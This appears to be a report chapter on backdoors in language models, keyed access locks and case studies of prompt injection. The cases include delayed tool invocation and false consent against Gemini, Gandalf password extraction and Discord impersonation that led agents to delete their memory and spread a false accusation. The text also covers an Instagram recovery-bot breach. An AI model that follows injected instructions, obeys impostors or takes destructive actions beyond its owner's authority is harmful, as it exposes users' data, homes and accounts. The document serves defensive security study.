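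Detecting a trigger inside a model may not show how to disable it. *LLM Forensics* (2026) studied two models, with about 1 billion and 8 billion parameters, that switched from English to French or German when prompted with fixed phrases. It used sparse autoencoders, which break a model's activations into simpler patterns called features. Some features almost perfectly distinguished prompts with the trigger from those without it, but the features that detected the trigger did not always control the response. Removing certain other features suppressed the switch. A harmful backdoor may use different parts of a model, so a defender would have to find the right features again.

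Retraining has had mixed results. Further pretraining on clean data slowly weakened the language switch in Souly and colleagues' experiment, but standard safety training failed to remove the backdoors in *Sleeper Agents*, and clean fine-tuning left *ASPIRER*'s triggers working. A more promising method is targeted latent adversarial training, which disturbs a model's activations to bring out bad behaviour and trains the model to behave well despite this. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* reports that it removed backdoors more effectively in the tested models, without knowledge of the trigger. However, a defender who never finds the trigger cannot test directly whether it still works. Some backdoors may also be undetectable in principle. Goldwasser and colleagues used cryptography to construct such backdoors for simpler models.

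### Triggers in released models

Some publicly available models contain triggers that researchers planted. The organisers of the 2024 competition released their five poisoned models for others to study. The triggers in these models bypass safety training, but the models are labelled as test material, so they are not evidence of a hidden attack.

There is also direct evidence of triggers in *Gaperon* (2025), a family of English and French language models. *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits* (2026) shows samples of the training data in which trigger sequences come before a switch from English into French or German. These triggers only change the output language and do not make the models answer requests they would otherwise refuse.

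The evidence is weaker for DeepSeek-R1, a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. For *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025), the security company CrowdStrike gave the model 50 coding tasks and varied the description of the customer in the system prompt. When the prompt contained no trigger words, 19% of the programs had vulnerabilities. The rate rose to 27.2% when the prompt said that the code was for an industrial control system in Tibet. References to Uyghurs and to Falun Gong, a religious movement banned in China, also led to less secure code. R1 refused to write code for Falun Gong in 45% of cases, while Western models almost always agreed.

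The effect on refusals is large and clear, but the change in code quality is less certain. CrowdStrike collected 250 responses for each of 121 descriptions. If the 19% baseline also came from 250 responses, the increase of 8.2 percentage points has a margin of error of about 7 points, even before allowing for the number of descriptions tested. Another language model scored the responses, and it was 91% accurate on 85 that a person had also scored. But chance alone is unlikely to explain why several politically sensitive subjects had the same effect, and CrowdStrike describes some of the differences as statistically significant.

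None of this shows that anyone planted a backdoor. CrowdStrike thinks it unlikely that DeepSeek deliberately trained the model to write insecure code, and suggests that training it to follow Chinese political rules may have taught it to associate these subjects with bad behaviour more generally. Even with the Tibet description, R1's code was less likely to be vulnerable than code from some other models without any trigger words. Technology Decisions' *CrowdStrike says it found a killswitch in DeepSeek* gives their rates as 43% for a smaller version of R1 and 51% for a Western model of similar size. An impersonator could not use the trigger words to gain access directly, because they made R1 less helpful or less careful. But an attacker could use the vulnerable code to get into a system that a customer built with it.

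## Models that check a password or key themselves

A developer can also plant a trigger and give it only to authorised users, using the mechanism behind malicious backdoors to control access. The resulting keyed model releases some knowledge or ability only when a secret key is present. For example, a hospital could use one model that answers doctors' questions about prescription drugs and refuses the same questions from the public. Someone falsely claiming to be a doctor should not have the key.

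The designs differ mainly in where they keep the secret. The simplest put a password in the prompt and ask the model to check it. Others train the model to respond to a key or to a signal that stands in for one. In a third group, the key rearranges the model's internal numbers or selects an extra set of them.

### A password in the prompt

The firm with the office assistant could write a password into the system prompt and tell the model to discuss salaries only with people who give it. The model then needs access to the password to check it, but must never reveal it. Ordinary login software has an easier task because it can compare passwords without holding a conversation that could reveal them.

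Gandalf, a public game run by the security company Lakera, tests how well models keep a password secret. The system prompt gives the model the password, and a player tries to get the model to disclose it. The correct password opens the next level, which has a different or stronger defence. *Gandalf the Red* (Pfister, Volhejn and colleagues, 2025) reports that more than a million players have sent over 40 million prompts and password guesses since May 2023. Tensor Trust is another crowd-sourced attack game.

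Pfister and colleagues also ran a randomised version in October and November 2024, in which 15,448 players sent 279,675 prompts. The game assigned each player one of three OpenAI models (GPT-3.5, GPT-4o mini or GPT-4) and one of three tasks (general chat, summarising text or discussing a fixed topic). After two easy levels, players faced three defences in random order: a filter for telltale strings such as "password", a second call to the model to judge the exchange, and a longer, stricter system prompt. The last level combined all three defences.

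Players could get past the filter by asking for the password in an altered form, such as backwards, so that the reply did not contain the string the filter searched for. Attackers also use ciphers, odd spellings and role play to disguise their requests. Each defence caught some attacks that the others missed. When Pfister and colleagues resubmitted the last prompt from each session to all three defences, only 14.5% of the attacks failed against every one.

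The combined level was much harder. Of the players who tried it, 2.9% succeeded in general chat, 6.3% in summarising and 6.4% in the fixed-topic version. However, a password only has to leak once. If 100 such players attack independently and each has a 2.9% chance, the chance that at least one succeeds is

1 − 0.971¹⁰⁰ ≈ 95%.

Stricter defences also affect honest users. Pfister and colleagues sent each defended model 1,000 ordinary prompts and 60 legitimate prompts written to resemble attacks. For most defences, the share of requests that got through differed greatly between the two sets, so a defence that seems harmless in general chat could be a nuisance on an IT help desk, where people often ask about passwords. The strict system prompt also made answers shorter and changed their content even when the model did not refuse, so a firm that counted only refusals would miss these effects.

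Ending a session after three suspicious prompts stopped 75% of the attacks that had got past all three defences. It would also shut out an honest user who asked several borderline questions.

These models are now old, and newer ones may be better at keeping a password secret. But Gandalf tests only whether an attacker can extract the password, and an attacker who can't may still persuade the model to discuss salaries without it. The firm can avoid both problems by having the application check the password and open the salary files only if it is correct, so that the model never needs the password.

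### Training a model to recognise a key

An application can't withhold knowledge stored in a model's own weights the way it can withhold a file. One alternative is to train the model to hide what it knows until it sees a key. In 2024, Greenblatt and colleagues trained password-locked models, which imitate a weaker model when the password is absent. They used them to test whether researchers can uncover a model's hidden abilities. *Toward Open Weight Models Without Risks* (El Feghali, Patel and colleagues, 2026) reports that a few demonstrations were enough to recover the locked abilities without the password.

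Liu, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *SUDOLM*, designed a similar lock for access control. It works as follows:

1. The developer chooses which knowledge to restrict and generates a key of ten random tokens.
2. For each restricted question, the developer prepares a full answer and a refusal. The training data ranks the full answer higher when the key comes before the question, and the refusal higher when it does not.
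3. For ordinary questions, the data always ranks the full answer higher.
4. The developer trains the model on these rankings, and authorised users then put the key in the system prompt.

The training method is direct preference optimisation, which minimises

loss = −log σ(r(x, y₊) − r(x, y₋)), where r(x, y) = β log [f(y | x) / f₀(y | x)].

Here x is the input, y₊ is the higher-ranked response and y₋ is the lower-ranked one. The function f gives the probability that the model now assigns to a response, and f₀ gives the probability before this training. The constant β limits how far the model moves from its starting point, and σ converts any number to a value between 0 and 1. The loss falls as the model favours y₊ more strongly over y₋. Adding the key to x swaps the two responses, so the model learns to prefer one response to a question when the key is present and the other when it is absent.

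Liu and colleagues tested this on Llama 2 7B, Llama 2 13B and Llama 3 8B. In one experiment, they restricted medical knowledge. In the other, they taught each model facts about 200 invented authors and then locked the facts about 20 of them.

With the key, the models did about as well as models trained on the same material without a lock. GPT-4 gave Llama 3's medical answers 92.5 points, compared with 91.8 for the unlocked version. Liu and colleagues say the models refused without the key, but their accuracy, precision and recall figures imply some leakage. The models answered fewer than 1% of the restricted medical questions. For questions about the invented authors, the figures imply leakage of about 1% for Llama 2 13B, 11% for Llama 3 and 17% for Llama 2 7B. A lock on a few facts therefore seems less reliable than a lock on a whole subject, perhaps because the restricted questions are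 then so similar to the permitted ones.

The SudoLM paper tested only one attack, guessing the key. It tried ten wrong keys at each of three lengths, and the models refused every restricted question. It is unclear why models that sometimes answered these questions with no key never did so with a wrong one. An attacker is unlikely to guess, and could instead try a jailbreak or try to make the model reveal the key. Bullwinkel and colleagues recovered planted triggers from models that had memorised them. A SudoLM key is also a trigger, and it appears in thousands of training examples, so the model may have memorised it too.

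El Feghali and colleagues point out a further weakness in any lock that depends on text in the prompt. Someone who has the model's weights can train it to show the locked behaviour without learning the key. A provider can reduce this risk by keeping the weights on its own computers instead of releasing them.

### A signal that the user never handles

In SudoLM, users hold the key and can pass it on. *sudoLLM* (Saha, Chaturvedi and colleagues, 2025) avoids this by having the system signal whether the user is authorised. After a user logs in, the system looks up whether they are an authorised expert or a member of the public. A small language model then rewrites their question using a vocabulary that depends on that status, and the main model receives only the rewritten question.

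The two groups share the 500 most common words. The system divides the tokens for rarer words at random into two halves, one for each group. While rewriting, the small model gives every possible next token w a score l(w), and the system adjusts it to

l(w) if w is in the shared vocabulary or the group's own half, and l(w) − 10 otherwise.

Subtracting 10 from a token's logit makes that token about 22,000 times less likely relative to tokens the system leaves unchanged. A question about magnets might therefore contain "essential" if it comes from an expert and "necessary" if it comes from a member of the public. The difference is hard for a person to notice, but the main model can learn it. Saha and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 mini on 6,000 questions in both versions. For medical and legal questions, they paired the expert version with an answer and the public version with a refusal.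 For trivia, they paired both versions with an answer.

An impostor gains nothing by copying an expert's wording, because the system rewrites the impostor's question too. The rewriting also changed little of the questions' meaning. Another model, o1, correctly answered 89.2% of a set of exam questions in their original form and over 88% in each rewritten form.

The table shows how often each main model refused the public and answered the experts. The first two rows come from the same sources as the training data, and the others come from collections the models had not trained on.

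| Questions | GPT-4o refused public | GPT-4o answered experts | GPT-4.1 mini refused public | GPT-4.1 mini answered experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical forum | 100% | 98.8% | 100% | 97.2% |
| Legal forum | 100% | 98.8% | 100% | 98.6% |
| MedQA (medical exams) | 100% | 94.6% | 63.8% | 100% |
| MMLU (medicine) | 100% | 98.8% | 56.6% | 100% |
| LegalBench | 100% | 84.8% | 98.0% | 94.8% |
| MMLU (law) | 99.8% | 95.8% | 87.2% | 96.6% |

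GPT-4o continued to refuse the public's questions on new material, although it also wrongly refused experts about 15% of the time on LegalBench. GPT-4.1 mini answered more than a third of the public's questions on both new medical sets, when it should have refused them. It had a perfect refusal rate on questions like those in the training data, so a firm that tested it only on those would have missed the problem.

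Saha and colleagues also tried a jailbreak that gives the model the opening words of a real answer and asks it to continue. It succeeded against GPT-4o at most 0.6% of the time, compared with 6.6% to 21% when the model had only written instructions about who could see what. Against GPT-4.1 mini, it still succeeded 23% to 44% of the time. When the researchers repeated one version of the attack on GPT-4o with the expert's signal, the success rate rose from 0.4% to 93.3%, so the model was relying on the signal and had not simply become better at recognising the attack.

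In this design, the login software determines who is authorised and the model only acts on the result. A provider could also send experts and the public to different models after login, much as some companies offer verified accounts less restricted models. Saha and colleagues acknowledge this option but argue that running two models costs more and that the public's model would still be open to jailbreaks. Their own scheme offers no extra protection if someone steals an expert's password or gains direct access to the main model.

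### Keys that rearrange the weights

Releasing a model's weights makes all the locks described so far much weaker, because an attacker can retrain the model or skip the login. El Feghali and colleagues designed Tiered Language Models for this situation. The key lists which attention heads and individual neurons to swap with counterparts in other layers, involving about 5% of the weights. Anyone can run the released model as it is, but a key holder can make the swaps to get a second model with extra abilities.

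Swapping parts of an ordinary model would ruin it, so the developer has to prepare for the key from the start of training. In the first stage, the model learns from public text in both arrangements. Training in the keyed arrangement updates all the weights, while training in the public arrangement updates only the weights that stay in place, so the public arrangement learns to rely on those. In the second stage, the developer freezes those weights and trains the swappable ones on private data in the keyed arrangement, with a penalty for changing the public model's behaviour.

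El Feghali and colleagues tested models with 180 million and 650 million parameters, both tiny by current standards. The smaller one memorised 400 invented biographies and recalled all of them with the key and none without it. The larger one learned Spanish only in the keyed arrangement. It also learned to follow instructions, winning more than 85% of comparisons on a standard test with the key and about 15% without it. The extra training can require as little as 5% more computation.

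They tried three attacks on the model with the biographies:

- **Retraining:** The attacker trained the public arrangement on half of the biographies. After 100 passes through them, the model still recalled none of the other half.
- **Part of the key:** The attacker made a random selection of the correct swaps. Recall stayed near zero until he knew more than 90% of them.
- **Inspecting the weights:** The attacker looked for unusually large or small values. This partly revealed which weights the key moves, but not where they go.

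El Feghali and colleagues contrast the first result with password-locked models, whose hidden abilities returned after a little retraining. But examples of a skill help a model recover the rest of that skill, whereas the biographies describe invented people whose ages and salaries are unrelated, so half of them could never help an attacker work out the rest. The experiment shows that retraining did not recover the hidden facts, but it leaves open how quickly an attacker could restore a hidden ability such as writing Spanish or, in a larger model, designing a virus. El Feghali and colleagues also stress that they have no cryptographic proof of security and did not test an attacker who searches for the swaps systematically.

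### Keys that the serving software applies

Two other designs change how an existing model runs, and both depend on the software around it. *Key-Conditioned Orthonormal Transform Gating (K-OTG)* (Khan, 2025) scrambles the list of numbers that a model computes just before it chooses its next token. It reorders the numbers, flips some of their signs and reflects them in several directions. These steps lose no information, so the correct key can reverse them exactly. The software derives a new scramble for each request from a secret on the server, so an attacker cannot learn one and reuse it.

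Khan first fine-tunes the model on two versions of each example, one with a key and the normal answer, and one with no key and a marker that means "blocked". General questions, code and mathematics have separate keys. On Llama 3.2 3B and Qwen2.5 1.5B, the right key unlocked useful answers to at least 91% of prompts, and a key for a different subject did so for no more than 10%. Without a key, the models' predictions of ordinary text became useless.

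The lock made both models about 40% slower. With the key, Llama solved 67% of about 20 maths problems, compared with 94% for the original model, but that is too few problems to measure the loss precisely. Khan did no dedicated red-teaming (testing by people who try to break the system).

In normal use, the scrambling may matter less than it appears to. When a request has no valid key, the service returns the "blocked" marker without generating an answer, so the software's check provides most of the protection. The scrambling would matter if that check failed. Khan assumes that nobody can remove the code that applies the scrambling, so the method is unsuitable for weights that users run on their own computers.

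*Tokenized Key-Gated Adapter Routing* (Shaaban and Elmahallawy, 2026) describes LOCKET, a system that uses a key to choose between adapters, which are small sets of extra weights that modify a fixed model. (A different method, from He et al. (2025), is also called Locket.) An organisation trains one adapter on its private documents and another on the same documents with names and other personal details masked. Its private tokeniser turns the 20-character key into a single special token at the start of the prompt. A small network called a router reads the model's activations at that position and selects an adapter. The system then removes the key and generates the answer. If the key is missing or wrong, the system uses the adapter trained on the masked documents.

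The key's position protects the router from prompt injection. These models process text from left to right, so the activations at the first position cannot depend on anything that comes later, and nothing an attacker writes further on can change which adapter the router selects. Shaaban and Elmahallawy confirmed this on 3,922 prompts, including jailbreaks and genuine keys in the wrong place. They also tried all 128,259 tokens in the vocabulary at the first position, and only the key opened the unmasked adapter. The interface must therefore accept only text, because someone who could submit token numbers directly would need at most 128,259 attempts, however long the key was.

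Even the right adapter can reveal private information. In one test, the attacker had 50 candidate names for a gap in a European Court of Human Rights case and picked the one to which the model assigned the highest probability. Across five models, the attacker was right 23% to 66% of the time with the key and 5% to 12% without it, while random guessing would give 2%. Another test measured the share of personal details from the training data that appeared when the models generated text freely. For court cases, the share without the key was at most 1.1%. For Yelp reviews, Qwen3-8B reproduced 4.8% of the details with the key and 2.1% without it. Shaaban and Elmahallawy acknowledge that the protection can be no better than the masking. With the key, the models predicted text about as well as models fine-tuned on the raw documents, and the router added less than 4% to the response time.

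### Guessing a key and losing one

If a key is equally likely to be any of N values, an attacker who makes Q different guesses succeeds with probability

P = min(1, Q / N).

The table compares two short passwords with the kind of key LOCKET uses, 20 characters chosen at random from 62 letters and digits.

| Secret | Possible values | Chance of success in 1,000 guesses | Time to try all at 100 a second |
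|---|---|---|---|
| Four digits | 10,000 | 10% | 100 seconds |
| Six random lower-case letters | 309 million | 0.0003% | 36 days |
| 20 random letters and digits | 7 × 10³⁵ | about 1 in 7 × 10³² | 2 × 10²⁶ years |

Limiting the number of attempts can make even a short password fairly safe. With three tries, an attacker has a 0.03% chance of guessing four random digits. People tend to choose passwords that are easy to remember, though, and an attacker will try those first. A model with no memory of earlier conversations also cannot count attempts across them, so the application has to count them. A long random key, such as SudoLM's ten random tokens, needs no such limit.

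None of this helps once the attacker has the key. He needs one guess, and P is 1 whether the key has four characters or 20. The risk also grows with the number of people who share it. Suppose that a firm gives the same key to 200 employees and each has a 1% chance of leaking it in a given year, through a forwarded email, a screenshot or a stolen laptop. If the leaks are independent, the chance of at least one is

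1 − 0.99²⁰⁰ ≈ 87%.

Replacing the four-digit password with the long key would not change this figure. The firm also cannot tell who is using a shared key, so it cannot distinguish the employee who leaked it or the outsider who bought it from any other user.

The designs differ more in how they recover from a leak than in how they resist guessing. With sudoLLM, the firm can suspend the stolen account without affecting other users. LOCKET's owner replaces the key and retrains the small router, without changing the main model or the adapters. SudoLM is trained to recognize one fixed key, so replacing it would require further training to add the new key and make the model forget the old one. A Tiered Language Model is the hardest to repair because its developer cannot change copies that people have already downloaded. Any one key holder could publish the unlocked model or the key, which is a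 file of about 13 kilobytes for the larger test model.

An attacker may not need to steal the key. If the manager unlocks a keyed model and then asks it to summarize her inbox, the model is still unlocked when it reads the outsider's email. LOCKET's router would correctly select the unmasked adapter because her key is genuine, but the model cannot use the key to determine which of the instructions that follow are hers.

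## Case reports of assistants and agents that obeyed the wrong person

In the experiments described so far, researchers chose the models, the prompts and usually the software around them. The three groups of case reports below describe attacks on complete systems, with their makers' controls in place. Security researchers attacked Google's Gemini assistant through their own accounts, a university laboratory invited colleagues to break its agents, and hackers took over thousands of Instagram accounts through a support chatbot.

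A single case report can prove that a failure happens in a working system, but not how often. Measuring the frequency would require counting every attempt, including the unsuccessful ones, which researchers seldom publish and criminals have no reason to disclose. Case reports are more useful for their detail, since they often record which control the attacker faced, why it failed and what the maker changed afterwards.

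### An ordinary reply taken as consent

Gemini can read a user's email and documents and operate other services through tools. In November 2023, when the assistant was still called Google Bard, the security researcher Johann Rehberger tested how it handled text containing an attacker's instructions. He reported on his blog, Embrace The Red (*Google Gemini*, 2024), that such text could make the assistant call its tools for flights, hotels and YouTube, but not the tool that opens the user's email and documents. Rehberger concluded that Google had anticipated the attack. Once the assistant read untrusted text, it could not use its most sensitive tool until the user's next message.

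The attacker's text stayed in the conversation after that block ended. Rehberger wrote an email with an instruction that applied to the user's next request. Gemini summarised the email without opening any documents. When the user then asked for something else, it searched the user's files for a document about cats and copied its text into the chat. Rehberger calls this delayed tool invocation. In this version, any message from the user would trigger it.

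The immediate damage was small, because the document reached only the user's own chat and Google had already closed one known route for sending a chat's contents elsewhere. Rehberger warned that the technique would become much more serious if Gemini gained tools that could write or send things. He had reported it to Google in November 2023. Google confirmed it was tracking the issue, but he did not know how it planned to respond.

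Google later gave Gemini a tool that saves facts about a user for future conversations. In Embrace The Red's *Hacking Gemini's Memory with Prompt Injection and Delayed Tool Invocation* (2025), Rehberger describes triggering this tool with a document about Albert Einstein. When the user uploads the document and asks for a summary, hidden instructions make Gemini include in the summary an instruction to save false memories if the user replies with certain words, followed by a friendly question about whether the user would like to learn more. When the user says yes, Gemini saves the false memories, including that he is 102 years old and thinks the earth is flat. The trigger words also included "no", so the attack was meant to work even if the user declined.

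Gemini also copied the planted instruction from the uploaded document into its summary, so by the next turn it was part of the assistant's own message. A filter that looked for instructions only in documents and tool output would have missed it there, where it took effect.

Google rated the risk as low in both likelihood and impact. That rating is somewhat reasonable, since the user has to open a malicious document and keep talking, and Gemini shows a notice whenever it saves a memory. Rehberger replied that the effect on one person could still be significant, because a false memory can influence every later conversation. He recommended that Gemini ask the user before saving anything, and also before using any sensitive tool once a conversation contains untrusted text.

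*Invitation Is All You Need!* (Nassi, Cohen and Yair, 2025) showed that attackers could do more as Gemini gained tools. It demonstrated 14 attacks on Gemini's web and mobile apps and on Google Assistant, using instructions placed in emails, calendar invitations and shared documents. The attacker only had to send an invitation and wait for the user to ask about upcoming meetings. Some attacks changed what Gemini told the user, such as by adding spam or false information. Others deleted calendar events, leaked emails, started a video stream of the user through Zoom, switched on a boiler or opened the windows of a flat.

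Google's controls at the time prevented injected text from immediately starting an unrelated service, so an invitation could not make Gemini operate the windows right away. According to *Gemini's Secret Affair* (2026), a report by Yair's employer, the security company SafeBreach, the researchers got around this with Rehberger's technique. The planted instruction took effect only when the user said something like "thanks", which people often say after an assistant finishes a task, and Gemini then opened the windows.

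Nassi and colleagues rated 73% of the threats they analysed as high to critical risks. Their method, adapted from car security, combines the worst harm an attack could do with a likelihood score, which is the average of six marks from 0 to 3 for how easy the attack is. Suppose an attacker needs only a laptop (3), no special skill (3), less than a day's preparation (3) and the victim's email address (2), can strike at any time (3), and relies on the victim asking a common question (2). The average is 16/6, or about 2.7, which counts as "very likely". If the attack opens the victim's windows, which counts as severe harm, the risk is "very high". If it also needed extensive help from the victim (0 instead of 2), the average would fall only to 2.3 and the risk would still be "high". The ratings are a reasonable guide to what Google should fix first, but they don't measure how often attacks succeeded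 or predict how often they would.

Nassi and colleagues reported the techniques to Google in February 2025. In a reply printed in the paper, Google called the techniques theoretical, although the researchers had recorded all 14 working on its live products. They had attacked only their own accounts, so the paper doesn't show that anyone had used the techniques on a real victim. Google added more requests for confirmation, stricter handling of links, and classifiers that look for injected instructions. The researchers estimated that mitigations could reduce the risks to between very low and medium.

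SafeBreach then tested the new defences by hiding instructions in message notifications that Gemini's voice assistant reads aloud. Any app that produces notifications could carry them, including WhatsApp, Slack and text messages. The old technique of planting an instruction that waited for "yes" or "thanks" now failed. Gemini refused to act on such instructions in 100% of attempts, though the number of attempts was not stated.

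SafeBreach found by trial and error that the window would still open if the injected text made Gemini ask whether the user wanted to open it and the user said yes. SafeBreach inferred that Google's check allowed an action if the user's last words made sense as an answer to Gemini's last output. Google has not confirmed this, but it would explain both results.

A check of this kind works only if the user understands the question. SafeBreach got around it by having Gemini ask two questions, a dangerous one that the user would miss and a harmless one that he would answer. In one version, the dangerous question was in Chinese, and the user took it for a glitch. In another, it was the text of a link, which Gemini displayed but did not read aloud. The user's yes to the harmless question was treated as agreement to open the window. Voice assistants are especially exposed because they turn on the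 microphone after asking a question, and a driver will not be looking at the screen.

The false consent also gave SafeBreach access to features it had failed to reach in the calendar research. Gemini saved a false name for the user in its long-term memory and scheduled a task to read his recent messages every day at 8 p.m. SafeBreach suspects that Google guarded these features more strictly, and that Gemini allowed access to them because the user appeared to have agreed explicitly.

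SafeBreach reported the attacks in August 2025. In November, Google confirmed that improvements to its content classifier had stopped them. SafeBreach does not describe retesting the attacks itself, and a classifier that recognises them may still miss variations.

Each of Google's controls was stricter than the one before, but an attacker could still influence the text the user was replying to. The meaning of a "yes" depends on the question, so an attacker who writes the question decides what the user has agreed to. A classifier makes this less likely. If ordinary code produced the confirmation screen, the attacker couldn't control its wording at all, though users could still approve it without reading it.

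### Agents that recognised their owner by name

*Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026) describes AI agents that mistook someone else for their owner. The study used six agents running on OpenClaw, open-source software that connects a language model to tools, a memory and messaging services. Each agent had its own virtual machine and an owner, and people could reach it by email or on Discord, a chat platform. The agents could run commands and edit any file in their workspace, including their own operating instructions. Over two weeks, 20 researchers looked for ways to misuse the agents.

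The agents' instructions named their owners, but the model had to decide whether a message came from that person. Discord identifies each user by a display name, which the user can change at any time, and a user ID, which stays the same.

An agent named Ash at first recognized an attempt to impersonate its owner, Chris. A researcher repeatedly asked Ash for information about other people, and Ash refused and referred the researcher to Chris. The researcher then changed their display name to "Chris" and asked again in the same channel. Ash noticed that the user ID belonged to the person it had just refused, and it refused again.

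The researcher then opened a new private channel under the same false name, where Ash could not see the earlier conversation. Ash accepted the name and began preparing to shut itself down. At the researcher's request, it deleted the files that held its memory, tool settings and character, changed its name, and reassigned administrative access.

The user ID was just as reliable in the second channel, but Ash apparently had nothing to compare it with. In the first channel, one ID had appeared under two names. In the second, there was only a name that matched the one in Ash's instructions. Shapira and colleagues suggest adding the owner's permanent ID to those instructions. They consider this a partial fix because an agent that also works on other platforms may not have a stable ID to rely on there. The model would also still have to compare the IDs itself, whereas code could compare them every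 time before running an administrative command.

After the two weeks ended, a researcher used the same trick to get Ash to spread a false accusation. Posing as Chris, she told Ash that a named person was planning to harm Chris and others, and that it should warn as many people as possible. Ash emailed the accusation to its whole mailing list and tried to post it on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, but an unrelated suspension prevented the post. Within minutes, other participants were asking about the message. Checking the sender's address would not have exposed the fraud, because the email did come from Ash.

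Several researchers had tried to impersonate an owner and failed before one of them thought of switching channels. Shapira and colleagues say they were not trying to estimate failure rates, and they did not record every failed attempt. The agents Doug and Mira both ran on Claude Opus 4.6, but when a researcher separately asked each of them to move a file, Doug refused and Mira complied. Ash ran on a different model, Kimi K2.5, but the agents did not all face the same attacks, so the study can't show whether the model made Ash easier to fool.

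Often nobody needed to impersonate the owner. A researcher with no authority over Ash said he was short of time and asked for a list of recent emails. Ash gave him 124 records, most of which had nothing to do with him, and later the full text of nine unrelated emails. Another agent, Jarvis, refused to give a stranger the social security number in one of its owner's emails, but disclosed it when asked for the whole email. The false name mattered for Ash because it had already become suspicious of the person asking. For many of their actions, the agents had no working rule that only the owner could request them.

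One agent did resist more elaborate claims of authority. It rejected encoded instructions in a fake system announcement, fake commands to turn off its safety settings, and more than 14 variations on false administrator tags. Several of these attempts involved openly harmful requests, such as stealing data or starting a car without its key, which alone may explain why they failed when a display name succeeded.

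Ash was also vulnerable to a delayed trigger in its own memory. A researcher persuaded it to help write a "constitution" for running the Discord server and to save a link to the document. Ash had agreed to an early version, but because it saved only a link, the researcher could change the rules without asking again. He later added "holidays" on which agents should behave in particular ways. When he asked Ash what day it was and told it to check the constitution, it followed the new rules and tried to persuade other agents to shut down. It also removed people from the server because the document listed them as banned.

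Another researcher tried to turn Doug and Mira against their real owner, Andy. He emailed them claiming to be Andy and warned that an impostor had taken over Andy's email and Discord accounts. Both agents dismissed this as a manipulation attempt. They then messaged Andy's Discord account to confirm who he was, and received a reply saying he was still their creator.

The agents correctly concluded that the reply came from the real Andy, but their reasoning was poor. An impostor who controlled the account would have given the same answer, so the reply was no evidence that the account hadn't been stolen. The agents also treated each other's agreement as support, although both relied on the same account.

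The researcher offered a photograph and answers to personal questions, but Doug refused them because the person making the claim was choosing what would count as proof. That was sounder than what was done by the chatbots in Abbas and Xu's study that wrote and marked their own identity tests. However, an owner who really had lost his accounts would be unable to regain control unless he had arranged in advance a form of proof that did not depend on the stolen accounts.

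### Instagram's account recovery assistant

When a customer is locked out of an account, the company has to distinguish them from an impostor who also claims to have lost the usual proof of identity. In March 2026, Meta announced that AI support on Facebook and Instagram would be able to reset passwords and handle other account problems, according to 404 Media's *Hackers Simply Asked Meta AI to Give Them Access*. By the end of May, hackers were using the Instagram version to take over other people's accounts.

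Help Net Security's *Hackers used Meta's AI support system to hijack over 20,000 Instagram accounts* (2026) describes videos in which attackers used a VPN to appear to be in the same area as the account's owner, then asked Meta's AI support assistant to link the account to an email address they controlled. Dagens PS's *Hackare fick Metas egen AI att lämna ut Instagramkonton* adds, citing TechCrunch, that the assistant sent a verification code to this address and offered to reset the password once the attacker had entered the code. Because the code went to an address the attacker had supplied, it did not verify that the attacker owned the Instagram account.

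The victims included the former Obama White House account, the cosmetics retailer Sephora and a senior official in the US Space Force. Attackers also wanted short usernames, which they could resell.

Reporters and Meta disagree about what failed. Whittaker (2026) writes in *Meta confirms thousands of Instagram accounts were hacked* that hackers repeatedly tricked the chatbot into giving them control. A Reuters analysis in the Miami Herald, *High-profile Meta AI chatbot breach spotlights security risks of automation*, likewise describes attackers persuading the chatbot to reset account credentials. Both reports suggest that a model that was harder to trick would have stopped the attack.

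Meta blames the code around the model. Its *Incident Notification* (2026), a letter to Nebraska's attorney general dated 5 June, maintains that the support tool "functioned as intended". Because of a bug in a separate code path, the system did not properly check that the email address given in a password reset request was the one on the account, so it sent reset links to addresses with no connection to the account. A week later, Meta's *Notice of security incident* (2026) told users that the cause was a bug in the account recovery system, without mentioning AI.

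The evidence favours Meta's explanation, but it is largely the company's own account, and Meta has an interest in presenting the failure as an ordinary bug. The letter identifies a specific missing check that would have blocked the attack whatever the chatbot had agreed to. The attackers' videos also fit this explanation, because they show people making a simple request rather than persuading the model to break a rule.

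A stricter model would probably not have solved the problem, because genuine owners who are locked out have often lost access to their old email too, and may ask to use a new address in much the same words. Checking the attacker's location did not help once he used a VPN to disguise it. Two-factor authentication did protect people, because an attacker who had reset the password still could not log in without a second proof of identity.

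Meta's distinction between the tool and the bug still does not excuse the design of the whole system. Meta connected a chatbot that anyone could talk to with a function that could change who controlled an account, and one missing check made this dangerous. Like the compiler in Hardy's story, the system used its own authority to carry out a request from someone who had no right to make it.

Only this one of the three groups of cases has a count of real victims. In the Office of the Maine Attorney General's *Data Breach Notices* (2026), Meta reports that the breach affected 20,225 people, began on 17 April and was discovered on 31 May. That averages about 450 accounts a day. In its letter to Nebraska, Meta calls the state's figure of 37 an upper bound, because some of the people who reset a password may have been the real owners. The total is presumably an upper bound too.

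Internal Meta documents list about 34,000 affected accounts, more than the official figure, according to a New York Times report republished by The Star as *In AI blunder, more than 34,000 Instagram accounts were attacked* (2026). Hackers breached 20,000 of these, matching the official figure, and changed the usernames of more than 3,500. Two-factor authentication may have protected some of the other 14,000. These figures do not give a success rate because they leave out how many attempts the hackers made and how many genuine owners used the tool.

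Meta switched off the recovery tool the day it discovered the attack, cancelled unused reset links and made affected users verify their identity again. In its letter, Meta promised to repair the email check before bringing the tool back, and in its notice of 12 June it told users that it had fixed the bug. Android Authority's *Hackers used Meta AI to expose over 34,000 Instagram accounts*, also drawing on the New York Times, reports that Meta paused only the password recovery experiment and kept the rest of its AI support running. By September, Dagens PS was reporting that Meta planned to offer the recovery function in more countries.

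This repair is easier to test than Google's classifier, because an email address is either on the account or not, and the code can reject every address that isn't. But an owner who has lost access to the registered address will need another way to prove who they are, and some of the victims told 404 Media that they could not get their case to a human.

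## Attackers posing as security professionals, and the checks meant to stop them

The hackers who took over Instagram accounts posed as the accounts' owners. Someone who wants a model's help with breaking into computers can instead pose as a penetration tester, a professional who attacks clients' systems, with their permission, to find weaknesses before criminals do. A tester and a criminal may send exactly the same request, and the model cannot detect which of them has the owner's permission.

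### An espionage campaign presented as a security test

Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes hackers who posed as security professionals. Anthropic detected the campaign in mid-September 2025 and attributes it to a Chinese state-backed group it calls GTG-1002. The group targeted about 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed a handful of successful intrusions.

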